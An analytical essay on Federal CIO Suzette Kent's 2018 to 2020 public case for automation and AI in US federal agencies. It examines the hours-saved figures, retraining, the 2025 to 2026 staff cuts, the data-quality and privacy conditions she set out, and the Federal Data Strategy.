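# Suzette Kent's public case for AI and automation in US federal agencies, 2018 to 2020

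## Who Suzette Kent was in government and what she argued

Suzette Kent, a business and technology executive, was the Federal Chief Information Officer (Federal CIO) of the United States from February 2018 to July 2020. The Federal CIO sets information technology policy for the executive branch and works in the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues management instructions to agencies. In speeches and interviews, Kent urged agencies to adopt what she called "automated technologies", which ranged from simple programs that copy figures between systems to machine learning and artificial intelligence (AI). She wanted agencies to start soon, and to accept stricter controls as they extended automation from routine office work toward decisions about what citizens receive.

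### Her career and her office

Kent came to government from banking and consulting. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Announces Intent to Appoint Suzette Kuhlow Kent* (2018), dated 26 January, lists her as a principal at the accounting firm EY and a former partner at Accenture, consulting president at Carreker Corporation and managing director at JPMorgan. Federal Times (2018), citing her LinkedIn profile, reported that she had never held a CIO post. But she had long worked on large technology projects, and in The Business of Government's *Interview with Suzette Kent, former Federal CIO* (2020), she said she had almost thirty years of experience in financial services and technology.

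The post of federal CIO is a political appointment that needs no Senate confirmation, according to Nextgov's *Trump picks federal CIO* (2018). Its legal title in Kent's time was Administrator of the Office of Electronic Government, and "Federal CIO" has been used since 2009, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Federal CIO Authorization Act of 2018* (2018). Some accounts say Kent joined the government in January 2018, the month her appointment was announced. However, the transcript in the House Oversight Committee's *FITARA 8.0* (2019) shows her answering a congressman on 26 June 2019 with "Sixteen months today," which points to a start date of 26 February 2018.

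Kent's powers were mostly to advise and convene. Under the U.S. Code's *Office of Electronic Government*, the Administrator, who serves as Federal CIO, advises the OMB Director on resources, recommends government-wide strategy, supports pilot projects and helps oversee how agencies handle technology investment, security and privacy. The Administrator also leads the activities of the CIO Council, which brings agency CIOs together, on behalf of OMB's Deputy Director for Management. The Deputy Director is the council's chair by statute, although Kent called herself the chair in her written statement to the House, *Testimony of Federal Chief Information Officer Suzette Kent* (2019).

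Kent could not run the agencies' systems. Agencies have their own CIOs, whose responsibilities for buying and managing technology date back to a 1996 law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chief Information Officers (CIOs)*. By the June 2019 hearing, for example, the Department of Health and Human Services and NASA had both stopped having their CIOs report to the head or deputy head of the agency, against the wishes of Congress and the White House. When a member asked Kent why, she referred him to the agency heads and said she would continue her conversations with them. Representative Mark Meadows had texted the NASA administrator, who promised to fix the problem. Kent remarked that a call from Congress "certainly seems to assist in getting action".

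OMB had some stronger powers. Kent told the same hearing that agencies needed OMB's approval to open or expand a data center. But a speech urging agencies to try AI was not binding, so agency heads could choose to wait.

On 4 August 2021, a little over a year after Kent left office, UiPath named her and six other people to its first Public Sector Advisory Board for a minimum term of one year. UiPath sells robotic process automation, the kind of software she had promoted, and said it then had 92 federal departments and agencies as customers. The announcement contains no sign that she had ties to the company while in office. The board also included Aneesh Chopra, the government's chief technology officer from 2009 to 2012. The appointment is a reason to read her later remarks on automation with some care, but a much weaker reason to doubt what she said in 2018 or 2019.

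### What the software does

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that carries out fixed, rule-based steps in existing programs. An RPA "bot" opens the same screens and fills in the same fields as an employee would. The CIO Council's *Robotic Process Automation in Federal Agencies* describes a NASA bot that creates procurement requests without a human operator. The council recommended RPA for repetitive tasks with stable rules and little need for judgment. It also warned that RPA automates the existing process as it is, so an agency can process a form faster without considering whether it needs the form.

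In machine learning, software derives its rules from data instead of having a programmer write them. For example, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a podcast from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, chief scientist Tim Persons described algorithms that help the Medicare agency pay legitimate claims promptly and identify fraudulent or mistaken ones. Nobody could write a complete list of what a bad claim looks like, so the software has to find patterns in data.

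AI is the broadest of these terms. The CIO Council used it for software that combines machine learning with abilities such as computer vision and language processing to solve complex problems. Persons's example of an office task was an airline's automated telephone agent, which understands a caller's spoken request and changes the flight.

The CIO Council placed all of this on one continuum, with RPA as the usual first step toward AI. That is a reasonable purchasing plan, since RPA is cheap and works on top of old systems. It is less helpful as a guide to risk, because a manager can check a bot's instructions line by line, while a claims model may have no comparable list to check. Success with procurement bots is therefore weak evidence of how well an agency will handle machine learning. Kent's phrase "automated technologies" covered both.

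### The two White House documents

Kent's case relied on the *President's Management Agenda*, the Trump administration's plan for running the executive branch. The administration published it in March 2018, within weeks of her arrival, and she probably inherited it more than she shaped it. Its three drivers were modern technology, better use of data and a retrained workforce. It also set goals that cut across agencies. One was to move staff from "low-value" to "high-value" work, and OMB followed up on it with a memorandum to agencies later that year. Another was about data, and the SBA's *New initiative aims to solve problems using data* names Kent as a co-leader of that goal.

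The second document was Executive Order 13859, which President Trump signed on 11 February 2019 and the Federal Register published as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It created the American AI Initiative, a strategy to keep the country ahead in AI research and deployment. Agencies that perform or fund research had to treat AI as a priority in their budget proposals, according to the National Law Review's *New Executive Order on Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The order also covered workforce training and guidance on regulation. It focused mainly on national leadership in AI, while Kent usually talked about getting agencies to automate their own work.

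### Where she made the case

Her main appearances on the subject were these:

- 6 June 2018: remarks on automation and data at a Data Coalition event in Washington, which Federal News Network covered in *Federal CIO Suzette Kent*.
- October 2018: remarks on keeping data management and AI investment in step, which Jackson (2018), in *Suzette Kent*, reported on the 25th.
- 27 March 2019: a preview of AI and data policy at an event of AFCEA, a professional association, with a short notice in PIFF's *Kent Previews Next Steps for AI and Data Policy*.
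- 28 March 2019: a keynote at FedScoop's IT Modernization Summit on the coming automation policy, which the news digest i360Gov summarized.
- 25 June 2019: a talk at the AI World Government conference, which the trade news site MeriTalk covered.
- 26 June 2019: testimony to a House subcommittee.
- 16 October 2019: a discussion of AI and jobs with Representative Will Hurd at the Bipartisan Policy Center, also in MeriTalk.
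- 22 July 2020: the GAO podcast, which came out as she was leaving office.

Most of this record consists of press reports of talks. Full transcripts exist for the hearing and the podcast, but for the other occasions we mostly have the few sentences a reporter chose to include. Some reports are a further step removed. For example, *Automation, Data Analysts Could Help Federal Govt Meet Data Cross-Agency Priority Goal* (Edwards, 2018) condensed another outlet's story about the June 2018 event. Reporters could easily have left out Kent's qualifications, so the blunter quotations need some caution.

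Her June 2018 remarks, the earliest on the list, already contain much of her later argument. She said agencies were producing more data than people could process. She compared going through one terabyte to watching 400 ninety-minute videos, and said software could do it in seconds. For that, she said, the data "has to be structured, and we have to understand it". She also wanted agencies to develop new roles, such as data labelers and model builders.

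According to Federal News Network, Kent estimated that the government would produce at least 163 zettabytes of data by 2025. That figure cannot be right. The same article says the Commerce Department produces up to 20 terabytes a day, and at that rate the department would take about 22 million years to produce 163 zettabytes. The number looks like a forecast for the whole world's data that Kent or the reporter mistakenly attributed to the government. Her point holds without it, since 20 terabytes a day is already far more than a staff can read.

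Former Federal CIO Tony Scott made the same point that day at another event in Washington, saying the government had to "automate like crazy" because it was short of people. Even with automation, he expected some agencies to need 20 to 50 percent more hiring just to stay even over five years.

### What she told Congress

Kent did not mention AI in her written testimony to the House in June 2019. In its one sentence on automation, she said OMB was working on a policy with "guideposts and controls" for automated technologies. Nobody on her panel, including Kent, raised AI or automation during the hearing. Yet according to MeriTalk, she had told the AI World Government audience the day before that federal leadership was "united in making this a priority".

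The subcommittee had called Kent to discuss the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act, a 2014 law under which Congress grades agencies on how they manage technology, and the members wanted to talk about data centers and old systems. That explains the gap between her testimony and her conference remarks, and the gap does not mean she was insincere at the conference. The hearing does show what Congress was pressing her on, since it was grading agencies on closing data centers and nobody at that session asked how many had tried machine learning.

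Some of her statement relates indirectly to her case for AI and automation. She told the members that investment in technology requires matching investment in the workforce, and pointed to a new academy that was retraining federal employees for cybersecurity work.

### The argument in six steps

None of Kent's recorded remarks set out her case from start to finish. The version below is a reconstruction, put together from her talks and from the administration's documents:

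1. Federal employees lose time to low-value work, meaning repetitive tasks and compliance duties that contribute little to an agency's mission.
2. Software can do many of these tasks.
3. Employees will use the time they get back for better work.
4. Agencies can supply the data that the software needs.
5. Oversight that rises with the consequences of a system's output can contain the risks.
6. Therefore agencies should start now.

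Some steps of this argument can be attributed to Kent more directly than others. The complaint about low-value work comes mainly from the management agenda, which cited a study that found the Department of Veterans Affairs spending over 150 million hours on documenting and recording information. Kent made the claim about what software can do in her June 2018 remarks. On jobs, *Suzette Kent* (Rivers, 2019) quotes her as calling fear of human obsolescence "not the best path forward" for AI. In that remark she is commenting on how to talk about job losses, without promising that none will occur.

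The steps on data and oversight are the most clearly hers. In 2018 she said, "We can't use the data if we can't understand it." The government-wide Federal Data Strategy followed in 2019, and in the GAO podcast in 2020 she again named data as the part of AI to keep "top of mind". In her AI World Government talk, she argued that oversight should match the consequences of what the software does. She contrasted software that merges three reports into one with software that helps decide whether a citizen gets an entitlement, and wanted more control over the latter.

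Kent gave her conclusion in the same talk: "Our goal is to get agencies just to start." She added that she wanted them to "buy something".

How much Kent has to prove depends on what an agency buys. The case for a bot that files procurement requests rests almost entirely on the first three steps of her argument, because the data is already in the forms and a mistake is usually easy to reverse. The case for a model that screens benefit claims depends on the steps about data and oversight, so someone could accept everything Kent said about the bot and still reject the model.

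The argument is also missing a premise. The first five steps, if true, show that automation would be worth having, but not whether an agency should begin this year or wait for cleaner data and settled rules. To conclude that agencies should start now, Kent also needed to claim that they learn more by trying than by waiting. The CIO Council attributed roughly that view to her, reporting that she encouraged agencies to learn by doing. The claim is easy to accept for a small office bot, since the agency itself bears the consequences of any mistakes. But mistakes in benefit decisions may harm applicants, and OMB was still writing the policy meant to protect them when Kent told agencies in June 2019 to start.

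## Low-value work, hours saved and federal jobs

The administration explained what it meant by low-value work in OMB memorandum M-18-23, *Shifting From Low-Value to High-Value Work*, dated 27 August 2018 and signed by Director Mick Mulvaney, not Kent. Mulvaney (2018) told agency heads that employees spent "tens of thousands of hours" a year on compliance activities left over from decades of rules. That figure is almost certainly far too low. The management agenda had already cited 150 million hours of documentation at Veterans Affairs alone, and by 2020 the officials in charge of the goal put the government-wide total near 500 million. OMB seems to have set out to reduce low-value work before anyone had measured it.

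Kent did not lead the goal either. The action plan *Shifting From Low-Value to High-Value Work* (Brigati, Brown, Warren and colleagues, 2020) lists two members of OMB's CIO office on the team, but not Kent.

### Needless requirements and repetitive tasks

The memorandum covers both needless requirements that should be abolished, such as a report Congress ordered years ago that duplicates a newer one, and necessary but repetitive tasks that software can help with. Mulvaney's main example of repetitive work was procurement, where he said staff performed "highly repetitive administrative tasks" that involved almost no decisions. He named RPA and AI as tools for that work.

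Abolishing requirements was slow, partly because OMB could not do it alone. By August 2018 it had lifted 59 of its own requirements. It had also worked with agencies on a list of 407 plans and reports to eliminate or modify, but Congress had required these by law and would have to agree to the changes. By 2020 the list had grown to 473, and Brigati and colleagues recorded that OMB had missed that winter's deadline for giving Congress the next version. Mulvaney's memorandum also added a requirement that agencies update OMB twice a year on how they were reducing burdens, though he wrote that the updates "are not intended to be burdensome".

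Automation could make needless requirements harder to abolish. Suppose an agency spends 400 hours a year on a report that nobody reads. Canceling the report would free all 400 hours. A bot might free most of them, but someone would have to maintain it, and employees would have less reason to complain about the report.

Rigas, Murphy and colleagues answered this objection in a 2020 post about the goal. Their plan was "elimination, optimization, and automation", and they quoted Bill Gates's remark that automating an inefficient operation magnifies the inefficiency. An agency should therefore drop the tasks it doesn't need and simplify the rest before automating them.

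That answer is right in principle, and there is some evidence that agencies followed it. Of more than 100 projects counted in the post, over 50 improved or standardized processes and over 30 used RPA, AI or similar software. But the same officials devoted much of their plan to getting agencies to adopt automation faster. That year, the Federal RPA Community of Practice, a network of federal automation staff, examined 23 agency programs and found that only eight could redesign a process from the ground up, while five had no capacity to improve processes.

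### How many hours the bots saved

The 500 million figure comes from a survey by the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for the rest of the government. According to Rigas and colleagues, more than 243,000 employees at 24 agencies responded. On average, they considered 13.2% of a 40-hour week, or a little over five hours, to be low-value work. The officials extrapolated this to the whole government and got about 500 million hours a year.

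That total is probably somewhat high even if every answer was accurate. Brigati and colleagues give the average as 275 hours per employee per year, which is 13.2% of 2,080 hours. A full-time employee who takes holidays or leave works fewer than 2,080 hours.

The best early source on the hours that software saved is the Federal RPA Community of Practice's *The State of Federal RPA* (2020). The 23 programs it covers had 219 automations running at the end of fiscal year 2019 and 460 by August 2020. Over the same period, annualized hours saved, meaning the staff time the bots would replace if they ran for a full year, rose from 285,651 to 848,336.

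Dividing the hours saved by the low-value hours gives:

848,336 ÷ 500,000,000 ≈ 0.0017, or about 0.17%

So the bots were covering roughly one low-value hour in 590, which is about the working time of 400 full-time employees. The community repeated the exercise a year later, in the Federal RPA Community of Practice's *The State of Federal RPA* (2021), with more than twice as many programs:

| Fiscal year | Programs | Automations | Annualized hours | Share of 500 million hours |
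|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 23 | 219 | 285,651 | 0.06% |
| 2020 | 23 | 460 | 848,336 | 0.17% |
| 2021 | 49 | about 1,000 | 1,499,105 | 0.30% |

Growth was fast, but some of the 2021 increase came from more programs answering the survey. The average automation saved about 1,500 hours, fewer than before.

These percentages are rough, partly because the 500 million hours rest on employees' own opinions of their work. The survey asked people to estimate the time they spent on low-value or tedious work in a typical week, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *GSA testing to see how much low-value work agency employees are doing* (2021). But tedious work can still be valuable. An employee may see no point in a payment record that an auditor later relies on, so employees should still spend some of the 500 million hours on this work.

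The figure for hours saved is no more reliable. Participation was voluntary, so the total leaves out programs that did not take part. The community called its 2020 hours preliminary, and in 2021 the programs assessed themselves. The true figure could be higher than reported because of the missing programs, or lower if programs overestimated their savings. Even if the real savings in 2020 were ten times the reported figure, they would have been less than 2% of the low-value hours.

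GSA's figures suggest that the 2020 total may be optimistic. Its bots accounted for roughly a quarter of that total, and the agency announced that they reclaimed more than 240,000 hours a year. Auditors concluded in November 2023 that GSA lacked evidence for the savings it claimed, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026). They told the agency to adopt measures of hours saved that an auditor could check, and to track what each bot cost. The follow-up in June 2026 found that GSA had made the corrections. These changes should make later figures more reliable, but they do not confirm the 2020 figures.

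Even accurate counts of hours saved would measure only capacity, the time staff could now spend on something else, and not how they spent it. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, told the Community of Practice that it tracked "hours contributed" instead of hours saved, because the employees were still there and had moved to more complex work. GSA used some of its freed time to support a team of six federal RPA developers. Both are examples of what Kent hoped for, though each was reported by the agency itself.

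In the 2021 report, the Army's finance program was more skeptical and advised new programs not to fixate on hours saved, because savings spread across hundreds of employees are hard to turn into money. Saving 300 people ten minutes a day each adds up to 50 hours a day, but no manager can assign those hours to a new project.

The action plan's target has a similar problem. Brigati and colleagues wanted to cut low-value work by 15% in two years, which they said could save "up to 25 million hours", but 15% of 500 million hours is 75 million. Either the target covered only a third of the workforce or someone made a mistake. The bots running in 2020 supplied about 3% of 25 million hours, or 1% of 75 million.

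The huge estimate of low-value work is therefore poor evidence of how much time automation will free. Kent could still be right that software can do many repetitive tasks. The government's first bots were only about two years old in 2020, and the savings may well have justified the cost for the agencies that ran them.

### What Kent said about jobs

On 16 October 2019 Kent discussed AI and employment at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. According to Federal News Network, she accepted that automation would take over some roles. But she said few of the people she talked to liked copying data from one report into the next, and they got "really excited" about using algorithms to reach conclusions faster. She also said "we" were creating more jobs in data and computing than anyone could fill, but did not make clear whether she meant the government or the country. She thought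 people should not be guided by fear, because the nation had been through radical changes in work before.

Reports differ on how dismissive Kent was of fears about automation. MeriTalk wrote that she "downplayed" them. In Nextgov/FCW's *AI disruption and STEM jobs*, she calls the worry about lost jobs legitimate, though mitigated by the jobs AI would create.

John Soroushian, an associate director at the center, mostly agreed with her. He thought the debate was often sensationalized, but he considered retraining and moving workers into new jobs a serious problem. Representative Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, was more worried about the speed of change. He expected the next 30 years of technological change to make the last 30 "look insignificant", and said the workforce had to prepare for disruption on a scale not seen since the Industrial Revolution. Hurd also wanted the government to lead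 in adopting AI and save taxpayers money, but he worried that the country lacked the trained people to keep up, and cited 38,000 open computing jobs in Texas.

Kent's historical point is weaker than it sounds. Maria Roat, then CIO of the Small Business Administration, had made a similar comparison the year before, after a CIO Council roundtable. In *Digital Transformation Artificial Intelligence and the Workforce*, Roat (2018) noted that agriculture employed nearly half of American workers in the late 1800s and less than 2% by 2008. New occupations did appear, but the change took more than a century, and Roat expected AI to spread much faster. Federal clerks would then have to learn a new trade in mid-career, whereas farm families had generations to move into other work.

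Her point about data entry is sound. Few people would object to automating the copying of figures between reports, though an agency should first ask whether it needs both reports. But the administration estimated that software could do much more than this. Nextgov/FCW's *What federal job automation looks like* (2018) reported a White House estimate that software could take over 45% of federal work activities, and 5% of occupations entirely. Employees rated only 13.2% of their time as low-value. If both figures are roughly right, most of the work that software might take over is work that employees think is worth doing.

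### Whether current staff get the new jobs

Kent's reassurance holds only if people whose roles disappear can get the new data jobs, a condition she did not spell out at the panel. Her office and the agencies were trying to make that happen, with mixed results.

Late in 2019 Kent told a summit of ATARC, a nonprofit that brings together government and industry technologists, that agencies were choosing uses of automation that "augment and empower" their staff. The most encouraging case was at the Agriculture Department, which had worked with the University of New Orleans and the RPA vendor UiPath to train finance employees to build and run bots, according to GovLoop, a news site for government employees. "So we didn't replace their job," said Venice Goodwine, the department's chief information security officer. The employees now oversaw work they had once done by hand. Kent joined UiPath's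 advisory board in 2021.

This kind of training has a good chance of working because it builds on what employees already know. Someone who has processed payments for years knows which exceptions will break a bot. But supervising bots takes fewer people than doing the original work did, so if automation spreads widely, there will not be enough of those jobs for everyone.

Across the government, most of the new RPA jobs went to contractors. The Federal RPA Community of Practice counted 216 full-time analysts and about 235 developers on the programs it surveyed in 2021. Contractors made up 62% of the analysts and 72% of the developers. Only about 150 federal employees held these jobs, and some may already have been technology staff.

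The Federal Cyber Reskilling Academy, which Kent oversaw and had cited in her House testimony, attempted a more ambitious change of career. Its three-month course trained people in a field where agencies had many vacancies. More than 1,500 people applied for the first class, and 30 (about 2%) got in. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber reskilling grads grow skills* (2019), the pass rate was high and graduates earned two professional certifications. Kent said she was "thrilled".

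Finding cybersecurity jobs for the graduates was harder. They were at grades 12 to 15, the upper part of the main federal pay scale, but cyber-defense analysts usually start lower. Mary Gabriel, a graduate who worked in acquisition at the Department of Homeland Security, said she had not found an analyst job at her grade. Another graduate, Shannon Riley, planned to use the training in her existing privacy job at the Department of Education. Kent acknowledged the problem with grades and said she was working on it. She also said many agencies had very small training budgets, while the academy cost more than ordinary on-the-job training.

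A few weeks after graduation, GovLoop asked how many graduates had moved into new federal jobs, and an OMB spokesman reasonably replied that it was too early to count. The academy showed that motivated federal employees can learn new technical skills quickly. It provided much less evidence about whether the government can move displaced workers into new careers, because it picked the strongest applicants from a large pool and they could return to their old jobs.

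### The staff cuts of 2025 and 2026

Kent's argument also depends on employees using their freed time for better work. In 2025 the government began shrinking its workforce on a scale that she had not discussed in 2019. Brookings' *How federal layoffs set the stage for greater privatization and automation* (2025) recounts that on 28 January the Office of Personnel Management emailed more than 2 million federal workers an offer of deferred resignation, under the subject line "Fork in the Road". An offer that broad could not have been based on a study of which tasks software had already taken over. By August more than 148,000 civil servants had left.

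Gregory Barbaccia, the Federal CIO at the time, hoped that AI would make up for the losses. In an interview in Government Executive's *Trump administration hopes AI can mitigate staffing losses, federal CIO says* (2025), he called it "the number one thing" that would help with staff shortages. His case partly resembled Kent's. He wanted AI to take on "manual, repeatable tasks", and his "holy grail" was for people to do things they had no time for before. But he described the immediate aim as getting the remaining employees "doing what they were doing before, but doing it way faster and better". Under that plan, the time AI saved would go first to covering for colleagues who had left.

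At 2,080 hours each, 148,000 full-time employees work about 308 million hours a year. All the bots in the 2021 survey saved 1.5 million hours, or about 0.5% of that. Newer AI systems can do far more than those bots. According to Federal News Network's *Federal CIO Barbaccia leaving in August* (2026), the government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI by the summer of 2026, but that count doesn't measure the hours saved.

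GSA is the closest thing to a test case because it kept the 2020 approach of eliminating, optimizing and automating work. In 2026 it set out to save one million staff hours. Deputy Administrator Michael Lynch said employees would use the time to serve other agencies and improve procurement, according to Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026). Washington Technology's *GSA publishes ‘Elimination, Optimization and Automation’ playbook for government agencies* (2026) reported that GSA was more than halfway to its goal by June. Lynch also said about 70% of staff used AI regularly, up from around 15% at the start of 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026).

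But GSA had lost nearly 40% of its workforce, according to Guava News' *GSA Aims to Automate 1 Million Work Hours After 40% Workforce Reduction* (2026), which summarized another outlet's story. One million hours is the annual work of about 480 people. In 2020 GSA planned to extend its efficiency program to some 7,000 employees, and 40% of even that number would be 2,800. So although some GSA employees may well have moved to better work, the agency probably lost several times as many working hours as it hoped to save.

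There are signs that the cuts went too far for software to compensate. In August 2026 GSA was trying to "meaningfully increase" hiring, according to a headline cited in *GSA launches workforce expansion to enhance federal building services*, by the contracting news aggregator SamSearch. SamSearch linked the move to staff losses that had hurt the management of federal courthouses. This account is secondhand, and a shortage of building managers is weak evidence of how well AI handles paperwork, but it does suggest that the departures did not match the work GSA had automated.

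Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had served in the Biden administration, told Government Executive that AI worked well in government when employees led its introduction, but that firing experts and trying to replace their experience with AI did not work. In 2020, Rigas and other colleagues of Kent had likewise written that changes led by employees were generally more successful and lasted longer.

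Kent spoke about the new situation at an event held by ACT-IAC, a forum for government and industry technologists. The event was probably on 3 April 2025, when ACT-IAC (2025) listed her as the speaker on building a stronger federal workforce "in an Era of Cost-Cutting". By then she ran her own advisory firm. According to MeriTalk, she said there was "a little bit of chaos right now" and described the government's aim of a leaner workforce without criticizing it. She spoke mostly about training, which she called the "foundational linchpin" of the move to automation. Citing a study that went back to 2020, she warned that deploying advanced technology without investing in people's skills could hamper performance and create new problems.

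This was a more demanding position than the one she took in 2019 at the Bipartisan Policy Center, where she had emphasized the new jobs and the dull work that people would be glad to lose. Now she said there would be no benefits unless agencies trained "the people who understand the mission", and kept training them as the technology changed. She drew partly on her time in office, when she had sometimes found good tools in agencies but no way for staff to keep learning how to use them. Her advice is harder to follow when many employees leave, mostly voluntarily, because an agency cannot choose which of its experienced people go.

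The administration did address skills. Barbaccia said in 2026 that AI competence would become a core requirement for every federal employee, according to MeriTalk's *Federal CIO says AI, tech skills to become core competencies*. The administration also recruited from outside through Tech Force, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* describes as a program to place 1,000 early-career technologists in agencies for two years at a time. The new hires may fill some of the gaps Kent talked about in 2019, but the clerks whose tasks software takes over will still need retraining.

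## The data agencies need before AI is useful

On 24 October 2018, Kent told a Washington conference run by the chipmaker Nvidia that AI without investment in data was "like we have the fastest plane in the world and no fuel". According to Nextgov's *Federal CIO* (2018), she said AI projects would succeed only if agencies first understood the data they had, and that organizing it was "no simple task". She said data and AI were "two different journeys, but they have to go together".

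Kent also urged speed in the talk. According to NVIDIA, she showed a video set to Van Halen's "Right Now" and said she used the song "because we are not waiting".

At the AFCEA event on 27 March 2019, Kent named data, policy and interagency capability as the foundations of federal AI, and said data was the toughest in terms of investment, according to GovCIO Media's *Leaders Tackle the Current Federal State of AI*. Nextgov's *Kent previews next steps for AI and data policy* (2019) quoted her as saying that many datasets on Data.gov, the government's public catalog, "may not be usable". She called sharing data between agencies a "very timely process", presumably meaning a slow one. MeriTalk's *CIO Kent* reported that the automation policy her office was drafting would cover oversight of both data and models.

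### Seven conditions for usable data

Kent named several requirements for data. Nextgov's *Federal CIO* reports that at the Nvidia conference she wanted common classifications across government, and data that was secure, available and subject to defined "appropriate and responsible usage". In a sponsored interview, Carahsoft's *Executive Viewpoint*, she added high quality and large volume. In the 2020 GAO podcast she also asked for data that was free from bias, and for permission to use it.

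Suppose an agency wants software to predict which disability claims it should approve, and trains the software on ten years of its own decisions. Any one of Kent's conditions can fail in that project while the others hold:

- Common classification: one regional office marks a claim "closed" when it denies it, and another when the applicant withdraws it. Both offices follow their own rules correctly, but in the merged file the model cannot tell a denial from a withdrawal.
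- Quality: staff mistyped dates or left out medical reports.
- Volume: the agency has a million good records, but only 40 from people with a particular rare disease.
- Sharing: another agency holds the applicants' earnings histories and takes months to release them.
- Security: the records are excellent, but an intruder can copy or alter them.
- Freedom from bias: examiners wrongly denied one group of applicants more often than others, and the model learns to do the same.
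- Permission: applicants handed over their medical histories to get their own claims decided, and never agreed to a second use.

Bias is especially hard to catch because an ordinary quality check only compares the record with what happened. A wrongful denial passes this check, since the file correctly shows that the agency denied the claim. Adding more records of the same kind only reinforces the pattern in the model. To find the problem, the agency could ask experienced examiners to decide a sample of old claims again without seeing the original results, then compare the errors across groups, but this is slow and expensive.

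Kent warned in the podcast that historical data may still contain "things that we need to address". But a large set of past human decisions will probably never meet her standard of data "free from bias". It is more realistic to expect an agency to find out how its records are skewed, and then either correct for the skew or not train on them.

The investment Kent emphasized can help meet some of these conditions by paying for cleaner records, shared codes and better security. But it cannot produce more patients with a rare disease, or by itself give an agency permission to use people's information for a purpose other than the one they gave it for.

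### Privacy against accuracy

Some of the conditions also conflict. In the GAO podcast, Kent said federal agencies were debating how to balance privacy against accurate results. If an agency anonymizes its data, she said, it may lose facts such as age or gender that are "very important to the outcome". Age could well matter to a disability claim, since a 60-year-old worker usually finds it harder to learn a new trade than a 30-year-old.

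Removing gender to protect privacy also makes it harder for the agency to check whether its model treats women and men differently, a problem Kent did not raise. Removing such details does not guarantee privacy either. The Federal Data Strategy's *2020 Action Plan*, the government's first-year list of tasks on data, describes a growing risk that someone could identify people by combining publicly available datasets.

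Kent also mentioned de-identifying data in a way that lets an agency put it back together later. She said the agency needs special tools for this and has to authorize different uses separately.

Kent suggested that policymakers ask whether a use of data is appropriate in its context, whether the agency has permission from the data's source, and, if a citizen supplied the data, whether the use matches the purpose for which the agency collected it. She added that health, safety and welfare might give an agency other reasons to use the data.

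These tests would rule out some bad projects, such as feeding disability applicants' medical files into a model that screens job candidates. They don't settle whether an agency may use those files to train a model for disability claims. One official could argue that this matches the original purpose, because both uses serve to decide claims. Another could answer that each applicant supplied records for one claim only. The tests also leave open how much accuracy an agency should give up for privacy, and who decides. The exception for health, safety and welfare could cover most of what a benefits agency does.

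Kent acknowledged that agencies were still experimenting with this. After leaving office, she said in ThoughtSpot's *Former Federal CIO* that data collection was an agreement with citizens and that the government had to be very clear about what it would do with the data. That is good advice for new forms, but it does little for records that agencies already hold. Years later, GAO found that OMB's government-wide AI guidance did not fully address privacy, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

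Kent's other difficult case was the pandemic, which she called a "litmus test". She said that when data changes very often, an agency has to work to ensure that it is accurate, appropriate and free of manipulation. An agency can check a file of closed disability claims once and rely on it for some time, but infection figures that change daily need daily checks. Even if every figure from March was right, a model built on them may give misleading results in May.

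### What the Federal Data Strategy was meant to supply

The government's main answer to these problems was the Federal Data Strategy, which OMB issued on 4 June 2019 in a memorandum signed by Acting Director Russell Vought. *Federal Data Strategy* (Vought, 2019) set out ten principles and 40 practices, including matching the quality of data to its intended use and telling users what they may do with it. Nearly 50 career staff from across the government developed the strategy, and Kent was one of five officials who led the work.

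The Federal Data Strategy plan for 2020 turned the practices into 20 actions. Several correspond closely to Kent's conditions:

| Condition | First-year action | Original or revised deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Common classification | Repository of data standards | December 2020 |
| Quality | Guidance on measuring and reporting data quality | September to December 2020 |
| Volume | Better access to federal data for AI research | December 2020 |
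| Sharing | Pilot of a single portal for researchers who want restricted Census Bureau data | March 2020 |
| Security | Toolkit for protecting confidential data | December 2020 |
| Freedom from bias | Data ethics framework, including bias in AI | December 2020 |

No action was devoted to permission, though the ethics framework came close to covering it. Agencies also had to set up data governance bodies, update their data inventories and assess how well they managed data.

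Most of this was preparation. The plan required agencies to improve the accuracy and completeness only of open government data, which would not include confidential disability files. The one action devoted to AI served research and development more than agencies' own services. In July 2019, OMB had asked the public which federal data researchers needed and conceded that what was on Data.gov "may or may not" suit AI research, according to Nextgov's *OMB* (2019). The plan would have given an agency considering a disability model useful guidance but left its records unchanged.

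The strategy is also hard to reconcile with Kent's test of original purpose. Vought told agencies to reuse existing data where possible and to design new collections for reuse. He also told them to explain planned and potential uses to the public, which partly resolves the conflict. But an agency cannot explain a new use in advance to people who filled in a form ten years ago.

The Federal Data Strategy's *2021 Action Plan* (2021) reports that in the first year, agencies set up governance bodies and listed many more datasets in their inventories, and the government published its ethics framework and its toolkits on data protection and quality. The pandemic pushed back several deadlines. Others proved "unachievable because of a lack of published guidance" that agencies needed to do the work.

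The 2021 plan set a long timetable, with governance and planning in roughly 2020 to 2022 and standards and coordination in 2023 to 2025. Even that was optimistic. Kent had been working on common classifications in 2018, but participants at a roundtable described in ATARC's *Accelerating Federal AI Readiness* (2026) still named metadata, the labels that explain what data means and who may use it, as one of the biggest gaps in federal data strategies. They complained of inconsistent tagging and too much manual work.

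### Data first, or start now

Kent also urged agencies to start at once, which an agency could not do if it took the airplane comparison literally. The two pieces of advice are compatible if they apply to different tools. A bot that copies invoice totals into a payment system needs correct figures in predictable places but no training data, while a model that predicts disability decisions needs all seven conditions to be met.

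Kent blurred this difference in the Carahsoft interview, where she listed RPA alongside machine learning as relying on "high-quality and usually very large volumes of data". She was right that RPA needs high-quality data, since a bot will copy a wrong total just as it would a right one. But RPA doesn't need large volumes, because a bot works the same way on ten invoices as on ten million.

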